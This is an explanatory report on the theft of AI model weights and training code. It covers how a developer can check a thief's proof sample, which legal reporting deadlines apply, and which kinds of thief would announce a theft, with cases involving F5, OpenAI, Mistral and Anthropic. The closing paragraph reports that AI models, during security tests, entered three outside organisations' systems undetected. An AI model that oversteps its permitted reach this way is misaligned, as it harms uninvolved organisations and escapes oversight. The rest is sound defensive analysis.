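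The company should date the code in the sample by the arrival times in its own server's records, because the dates inside a Git commit come from the developer's computer and anyone can change them. The thief also chooses the sample. A thief who took the code in November can show a version from March, to hide when the break-in happened or to protect access that still works. The latest arrival time is therefore only the earliest the theft could have happened, and the theft may be much more recent.

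To prepare for theft claims, some companies plant canary keys in their code. These look like working passwords but open nothing, and they set off an alarm when someone tries them. A company can also give each supplier a slightly different copy, using harmless changes such as the order of two settings. If a copy turns up on a forum, the company can tell from the differences which supplier's copy it was.

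### A genuine sample proves possession

If the sample passes these tests, somebody outside the company has its files, but the sample doesn't show how they got them. The files could have come from a new intrusion, an old theft, a supplier's network, a former employee or another criminal.

To show that a theft is new, the company needs something in the sample that earlier thieves could not have had, such as a commit written after the last known breach. To show that the data came from its own network, it needs files that it never sent to anyone else. Nvidia could apply both tests to INC Ransom's 25 images by checking which of the documents shown it had sent to Ingrasys, in which version and when. If every image matched a document that Ingrasys held, the supplier would be the likely source. Even one document that Nvidia had never shared would be strong evidence of a theft from Nvidia itself.

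Failing to find such a document would not be conclusive, because the images show only about 25 pages from a claimed 650 gigabytes, and INC Ransom chose which pages to show.

### Checking a claim about weights

A claimed theft of model weights is easier to check than a claimed theft of business documents if the thief has an exact copy. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a different string. If the thief's file and the company's file have the same hash, the files are identical.

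A thief who merely quotes the right hash may not have the file, however, since companies store hashes in installation scripts and logs. The company can get around this by sending a new random number and asking for the hash of that number followed by the whole file. Nobody can calculate the answer without access to every byte. (Access may mean a live connection to the company's own storage, which would be worse news than a copy.)

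Any change to the file changes its hash, so the hashes will not match even if the model works just as well. If a thief has converted the model to another format, compressed it or trained it further, the company has to compare the weights themselves. Quantisation, the form of compression used on the leaked miqu model, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so 0.0312 might become 0.03. Over millions of weights, the rounded values still correlate very closely with the originals. Two separately trained models show almost no such correlation, even if they have the same design and learned from the same data, because each starts from different random numbers.

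Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Shuffling the units in a layer of a model, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's behaviour. If two models have separate origins, the order of units in one is unrelated to the order in the other, so their weights should match no better in their original order than after a random shuffle. The researchers measure the match, then shuffle one model many times and measure again after each shuffle. For unrelated models, there is a one in a hundred chance that the original match is better than all of 99 shuffled versions.

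They tried their method on all 210 possible pairs of 21 openly available models and correctly identified every related pair. It still worked when someone had trained one of the models on a lot of new text. A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the model's units, so the researchers devised a second version that first matches units by how they respond to the same input. The second version can also recognise individual parts taken from another model, which would help with a merged model like those descended from NovelAI's.

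All of these comparisons need some of the thief's weights, but a thief may offer only the model's answers, which are much weaker evidence. Anyone can pay to use a commercial model, save what it writes and claim it came from a stolen copy. A fraudster could also set up a website that passes each question to the company's own service and returns the reply. Or someone could train a different model to imitate the answers, a possibility people had to consider with miqu.

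Answers are more convincing if the public service could not have produced them, for example because the model is unreleased or because the company asked for numbers from the middle of the calculation, which its service never shows to customers. The company should still be careful about which numbers it accepts, because a few correct-looking weights from a model's final layer may not prove a break-in. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered that layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, by sending ordinary paid queries that cost less than $20 in total.

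### Asking for 20 short passages

A company can find out how much of a model a thief has, without asking for the whole file, by requesting short passages from random positions. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1 terabyte. The company picks 20 positions at random and asks the thief for the 64 bytes that follow each one. The answer is 1,280 bytes in total, small enough to paste into a chat, and the company reveals nothing about the weights by asking.

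A thief with the complete file can answer all 20 requests, while a thief with part of it can answer only those for positions in that part. If the thief holds 90% of the file, the chance of answering all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the thief holds half, the chance is about one in a million.

| Share of the file the thief holds | Correct answers to expect | Chance of answering all 20 | Chance of answering none |
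|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | Certain | None |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | Practically none |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | Practically none |
| 50% | 10 | About one in a million | About one in a million |
| 10% | 2 | Practically none | 12% |

Twenty correct answers show that the thief has most of the file, but not whether the thief has all of it or only 99%. A thief with 99% would answer all 300 of 300 requests correctly only about 5% of the time.

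A failed test proves less than a successful one. The thief in the bottom row of the table has 100 gigabytes of real weights and would still have about a one-in-eight chance of failing every request. A thief with even a complete copy could fail after converting the model to another format, because conversion moves every weight to a new position and the thief would send back the wrong bytes. The person answering might also be a negotiator who doesn't know how to open the file, or might refuse to take part. If the thief tries and fails, the company can rule out a claim to hold the exact original file, but it can't rule out a theft.

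The calculation also assumes that the thief couldn't predict the positions. If the company used the same 20 positions for every claimant, a thief could answer by passing on an earlier claimant's replies.

To check a sample sent by a thief, the company needs a record of the model to compare it with, but developers don't keep every intermediate version. Before deleting a version, they could divide it into one-megabyte blocks and save a hash of each block. The hashes for a 1-terabyte model take up only about 32 megabytes. The company could later check any complete block that a thief sent, but not a shorter excerpt of, say, 64 bytes.

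All these tests except comparing published samples require the company to talk to the thief. A reply shows that the company takes the claim seriously and may encourage the thief to ask for more. It makes sense to search the logs first and to leave any contact to the police or an experienced negotiator.

### When a criminal's post starts a legal deadline

Under each of the four main sets of rules that might apply to an AI developer, the reporting deadline runs from something the company learns or decides, not from a criminal's post. A post can still start the process, because a company that recognises its own files in a posted sample has learned of a theft.

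The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the broadest of these rules in 2023. A company that reports to the SEC must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide this "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. It can postpone disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

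Under this rule, an empty listing such as The Gentlemen's is a reason to investigate but isn't itself an incident, whereas a sample that matches the company's files is evidence of one. In explaining the rule, the SEC wrote that a company may know enough to call an incident material before the investigation ends if the incident affects its most important information. It also gave harm to competitiveness as an example of a material effect. A company could therefore have to disclose a theft of model weights even if nobody had misused them, provided that the model mattered enough to its business. The rule also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so it can apply to a theft from a cloud provider.

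*Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had made no regulatory filing about a direct breach of its systems. The lack of a filing could mean that the claim was false, that the data was stolen from a supplier, that the theft was real but Nvidia did not consider it material, or that an investigation had not finished.

In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV said it had complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the lending software company MeridianLink, had failed to report a breach within the four days allowed by the SEC's rule. The rule had not yet taken effect, and ALPHV was counting from the wrong event, since the four days begin when the company decides the breach is material. In 2025, banking groups asked the SEC to repeal the rule, arguing that extortionists use it to pressure victims.

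California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to AI developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer that found its model on a criminal forum would not have to report the theft under that heading unless it had led to such harm.

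The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It listed the theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. The developer would have had 72 hours to report after learning facts that gave it a reasonable belief that an incident had happened, so a convincing proof sample could have started the 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses a definition like California's, which requires death or injury. It keeps the 72-hour limit, which, according to Hochul's announcement of the agreement, runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

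The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of the four that names the theft of weights without also requiring an injury or a material effect on the business. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Those that sign it promise to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. They also promise to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

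| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Does it cover stolen weights if no further harm has occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule on cybersecurity incidents | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Yes, if the theft is material to investors |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
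| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours | No, as amended |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious breach | Five days | Yes, for developers that signed the safety chapter |

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must still report serious incidents without undue delay, even if they haven't signed. But the Act's general definition of a serious incident lists harms such as deaths, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer could argue that a theft alone doesn't qualify. The code also leaves "serious" open to interpretation, so a company might argue that the theft of a small or outdated model doesn't qualify.

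The two state laws may also face challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

Neither state law nor the EU code lists stolen training code as an example. If Mistral lost training code but no weights in May 2026, the EU code's five-day reporting limit would have applied only if the company considered the break-in a serious breach involving one of its models. A developer listed on the US stock market would have had to decide whether the loss was material. If it decided the loss was not material, the thief's advertisement might remain the only public notice of the theft.

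## Which thieves of model weights and training code would announce themselves

A developer that depends on the thief for news of a theft needs the thief to say something, and to say it before anyone else finds out. The chance of hearing first from the thief is therefore a product:

chance that the thief tells the owner first = chance that the thief speaks at all × chance that nobody has noticed by then

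A thief can announce a theft by sending a demand, advertising the files where the owner could learn of it, or publishing them. The chance that this is the owner's first sign of the theft depends largely on how long the thief waits. If a company has a 2% chance each day of discovering a theft, the chance that it still knows nothing after n days is 0.98^n. That is 87% after a week, 55% after 30 days, and 36% after 51 days, the gap between the first known attack and the first extortion emails in the Oracle campaign.

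Nobody has published measurements of how likely thieves of model weights or training code are to announce themselves. The figures below are assumptions, and they only illustrate how much that likelihood depends on the thief.

| Thief | Speaks within a year | Wait before speaking | Daily chance of discovery | Still unnoticed by then | Thief tells the owner first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal seeking payment | 70% | 30 days | 2% | 55% | 38% |
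| Spy for a state or rival company | 1% | 365 days | 0.2% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Insider | 10% | 120 days | 0.3% | 70% | 7% |
| Someone who wants the model public | 95% | 7 days | 2% | 87% | 82% |

A low figure in the last column can be good or bad. If the company raised its daily chance of discovering the criminal to 5%, the criminal's figure would fall from 38% to 15%, because the company would usually find the theft before the criminal announced it. The spy's figure is low because spies hardly ever announce their thefts.

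The 55% estimate for criminals may be too low. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers were the first to tell victims about the breach in almost as many non-ransomware cases as there were cases of extortion without encryption. But a large model takes longer to copy than most stolen documents, which gives the owner more time to notice the theft.

### Why a spy would keep quiet

Weights and training code are useful to a spy in different ways. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with stolen weights can run and adapt the model without further research. Training code might contain techniques that can improve several generations of the thief's own models, but to use them the thief needs processors, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them.

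A state or rival company that has stolen model weights and training code gains little by announcing it. Publishing the weights would also give them to its own competitors. Even a private message would prompt the owner to search its network, and the thief probably wants to keep its access so it can steal the next model too.

Some techniques can also leave the company without anyone copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. If a technique is short enough to explain in conversation, its theft leaves no unusual download in the logs, and the company might never find out, whatever the listener does with it.

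### F5: a year of access and no demand

F5 sells BIG-IP, a set of products that manage and protect traffic to its customers' applications. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that F5 discovered intruders in its systems on 9 August 2025. They had taken some of BIG-IP's source code and details of flaws that F5 was still working on. F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery, and told investors that the Justice Department had agreed to a delay under the SEC's rule.

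F5 described the intruders' access as "long-term, persistent" but gave no start date. Bloomberg reported at the time that it had lasted at least 12 months. F5 wrote only that it had "learned" of the intruders in August, according to the statement quoted in *A sophisticated nation-state actor breached F5 systems, stealing BIG-IP source code* (Paganini, 2025). BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that F5's own security staff noticed suspicious activity in BIG-IP's development systems. That is plausible, but F5's statement doesn't confirm it.

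F5 blamed a state for the breach, and Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter who named China. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also describes the breach as attributed to a China-based espionage group. None of these accounts mentions a ransom demand, and nobody is known to have offered the files for sale. If Bloomberg's figure is right, the intruders went unnoticed for a year and never announced themselves to F5 in that time.

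The thieves who broke into F5 had a reason to stay quiet. Details of an unfixed flaw can help a spy break into the computers of F5's customers, who include government agencies. BeyondMachines reports that F5 issued fixes for 44 flaws, including those whose details the intruders had stolen. If the thieves had announced the theft, F5 would have issued the fixes sooner and the stolen information would have been less useful.

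A spy who stole model weights could keep using them after the owner found out, because the owner cannot fix a stolen copy the way it can fix a software flaw. After discovery, though, the spy would lose any remaining access to the network, and probably the chance to steal the next model.

### Better security leaves the quieter thieves

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of security to match five levels of attacker. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says these attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The report lists 38 ways to attack. For the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to techniques and know-how, and listed 44.

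They conclude that an ordinary company could probably reach the third level, which adds meaningful protection against organised crime and insiders. The fourth and fifth levels might involve isolated buildings, government-standard background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Some of these measures may need government help.

A company can therefore stop many of the thieves who would announce themselves long before it can stop spies. Suppose that, without good security, it would suffer 60 thefts by criminals, 20 by spies, 15 by insiders and 5 by people who want to make the model public. With the chances assumed above, the company would first learn of about 28 of these 100 thefts from the thief. Now suppose better security cut the thefts to 10 by criminals, 10 by insiders and one by someone who wants to make the model public, but stopped none of the spies. The company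 would then suffer 41 thefts and first learn of about five of them from the thief.

The company would be much safer, with 59 fewer thefts. But it would first learn of a theft from the thief in only 13% of the remaining cases, down from 28%, and nearly half of the thieves would be spies. A company with better security should therefore be less reassured by the absence of a demand.

### Insiders and people who want the model public

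Whether an insider announces a theft depends more on motive than on access. An employee who takes or sells training code to a new employer has as much reason as a spy to keep quiet, but one with a grievance may want everyone to know. Both can use permissions the company granted, so the copying looks like work.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI*, a summary of a Reuters investigation from November 2026, says five people described concerns at OpenAI about access to code, research documents and internal tools. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects sensitive systems. If many employees have a reason to open the same files, a company will find it harder to spot the one who is stealing them.

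An insider can also steal information without copying any files. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Tangermann (2026) also covers the arrest in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Whoever planted such a device would need to keep it secret, because it would stop being useful once discovered.

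Some insiders make demands only after the company has caught them. In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Koreans working remotely under false identities had held employers' code for ransom after the employers discovered them. In such a case the company already knows it had a dishonest employee, but the demand could still be the first sign of theft.

A lone thief without a state's backing can also have a reason to stay silent, or at least to avoid publicity. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed new technology, and took details of the company's AI designs. According to Digital Trends, the hacker did not reach the systems that held OpenAI's code. The company told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, and the New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual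 with no ties to a foreign government, and no demand or sale is publicly known.

People who steal a model to make it public are the most likely to reveal the theft, though they may do so without contacting the owner or even naming the model. NovelAI's leaked files were recognisable within days, but the person who uploaded Mistral's "miqu" did not say who had made it.

### Why a criminal might sell the weights back

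The argument that people who steal model weights would keep quiet applies best to those who want to use the model. Criminals already steal AI companies' code and try to make money from it, as TeamPCP did when it asked $25,000 for Mistral's files. A thief like that may be able to get the most money from the owner, and would have to reveal the theft to ask for it.

Few other buyers would have so much at stake. If the owner sells access to the model, publication could cost it customers, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Suppose publication would cost a developer $400 million. If it puts the chance of publication at 50% when it refuses to pay and 30% when it pays, payment cuts its expected loss from $200 million to $120 million. It could then gain by paying anything up to $80 million, even though it thinks the thief might well break the promise. (The sum leaves out the risk that payment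 would attract more thieves.)

An owner might find it worth paying a thief to keep a stolen model private even for a limited time, because a model loses commercial value as better ones appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match the stolen model after two years with an eighth of the computing power. A thief who kept the model private that long would have given the owner most of what it paid for. A stolen medical record, by contrast, can embarrass the patient for life. Delay would be worth less to an owner concerned mainly about misuse, since an old model may still be dangerous.

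A criminal might decide that announcing the theft would attract too much attention. DarkSide, the ransomware group behind the attack that shut down the US Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, announced about a week later that it was closing, citing pressure from the US. If a group held one of the world's most capable models, it could expect police and intelligence agencies to pursue the group too. It might also stay silent because it preferred to sell the model privately to a state, or because it did not realise what it had.

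### What victims pay, and what they get

Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists, provides the most direct evidence on payment. In the last quarter of 2025, about 20% of the victims it handled paid, the lowest share it had recorded. Among victims of data theft without encryption, about 25% paid.

The two figures are hard to reconcile with Coveware's view that encryption puts more pressure on victims. Coveware found encryption in 68% of its cases. If the other 32% involved only data theft, only about 18% of encryption victims paid. The rates vary by quarter, so the 25% may have been a temporary rise.

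The median payment was $325,000 and the average almost $592,000. Coveware attributes the largest payments to victims who needed their systems decrypted, and finds that data theft alone seldom leads to a large settlement. However, the median victim had only 200 employees, and the figures are weak evidence of what a developer would pay if the stolen file contained its main product.

Several cases bear out Coveware's warning that paying does not stop criminals from keeping or reusing the data:

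- After British police and their partners seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, the National Crime Agency said it had found data from victims who had paid.
- Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, suffered an attack that month. Its parent company paid $22 million, as its chief executive confirmed to Congress. A second group then demanded money for the same data. The affiliate who carried out the attack had complained that the first group kept the whole ransom.
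- PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the thieves deleting the data. In May 2025 somebody used the data to extort individual school districts.

In the Change Healthcare case, the people who took the ransom apparently did not control every copy of the stolen data. The owner of a stolen model who paid a ransom would face the same risk, and a video of someone deleting the file could not rule out other copies.

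Thieves may still make demands even when few victims pay. Coveware argues that criminals persist with data extortion because it is cheap, and a thief who already has the files loses little by emailing a demand. But Coveware also expects some groups to return to encryption and others to find new ways to profit from access to a victim's network. A group that found a quieter way to make money might never contact the victim.

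### Storing, running and selling a large model

The size of a model's weights is less of an obstacle once the thief has copied them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A criminal who only wants to threaten publication needs little more than that drive and a convincing sample. File-sharing software can make publishing a large file easier, because each person who downloads a piece can pass it on.

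Running the model is harder, since the weights have to fit in the processors' memory. Twenty-five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each could barely hold the weights, with no room for the calculations. Renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $54,000 a month. A thief could compress the weights to half a byte each and fit them on seven processors, probably with some loss of quality. The thief would also need code that matched the model's design. A state or a large company could do all this easily, while a small criminal group might have to rent machines from a provider that could notice what the group was running.

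A criminal who wants to sell the use of an AI model can go after access tokens instead of the weights, as the group that Fireworks blamed for its first breach did. A token takes up almost no space, and the victim pays for the processors that run the model.

Selling the weights themselves requires a buyer who trusts the seller. The owner can check a thief's claim against the original file, but other buyers don't have that file. They could compare the stolen model's answers with those of the owner's public service, as people did with NovelAI's pictures, but not if the model is unreleased. The owner is therefore often the easiest buyer to convince, which gives a criminal another reason to approach it.

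Training code poses fewer practical problems for a thief than weights do. TeamPCP's whole Mistral archive would have fitted on a cheap memory stick, and a company is less likely to notice a theft that small in its outgoing traffic. But to profit from the training methods, a criminal would have to find an AI developer willing to take them. The threat to publish may also be weaker than with weights, since most people couldn't use the code.

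### Intruders who report themselves

Some people announce their intrusions because they want credit, a reward or new customers. Security researchers do this regularly, and in 2026 two groups of them got into the systems of leading AI developers.

The first was a team of three from the security company Hacktron AI. The team's own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), dates the break-in to 25 July. The team took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, one of which was connected to the company's main private code repository. To prove their access without reading anything secret, they used that employee's coding assistant to propose a harmless change to the code.

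*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the repository contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". Deutscher places the events in June, but the researchers' own date is more likely to be right. *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one of the flaws also exposed Meta's main products.

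The researchers alerted OpenAI about three hours after breaking into its user forum, according to Deutscher. They then moved on to the employee's account and the repository, and updated their report. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their first message. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI's own monitoring had detected anything. The researchers reported so quickly that they would probably have been first even if the monitoring was good, so the case doesn't show how long OpenAI would have taken to discover a thief who stayed silent.

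OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). TeamPCP had asked nearly four times as much for Mistral's code, and access to OpenAI's would presumably have sold for more. But the researchers could publish their findings under their own names, which is good advertising for a security company, and they did not have to find a criminal buyer. Even a small reward can therefore persuade people like them to report a flaw, though it is unlikely to persuade a spy.

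The second group was Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. In October 2026 Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through other companies' software. Tangermann, citing the Washington Post, reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and salary and job offer details. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said the intrusion had not exposed model weights or source code.

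Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. If so, its own staff had the first sign of intrusion. The statement leaves unclear how much they had missed, and Cathedral's report may have been the first full account of what the agents had reached. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its reward programme, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards for security research.

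Investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies have hired it. Publicity could be worth far more to such a company than any reward Anthropic might pay, so it had good reason to speak publicly about the intrusion and some reason to make it sound serious.

In another case, Anthropic itself broke the news in July 2026 that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models had been given a fictional scenario and told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.
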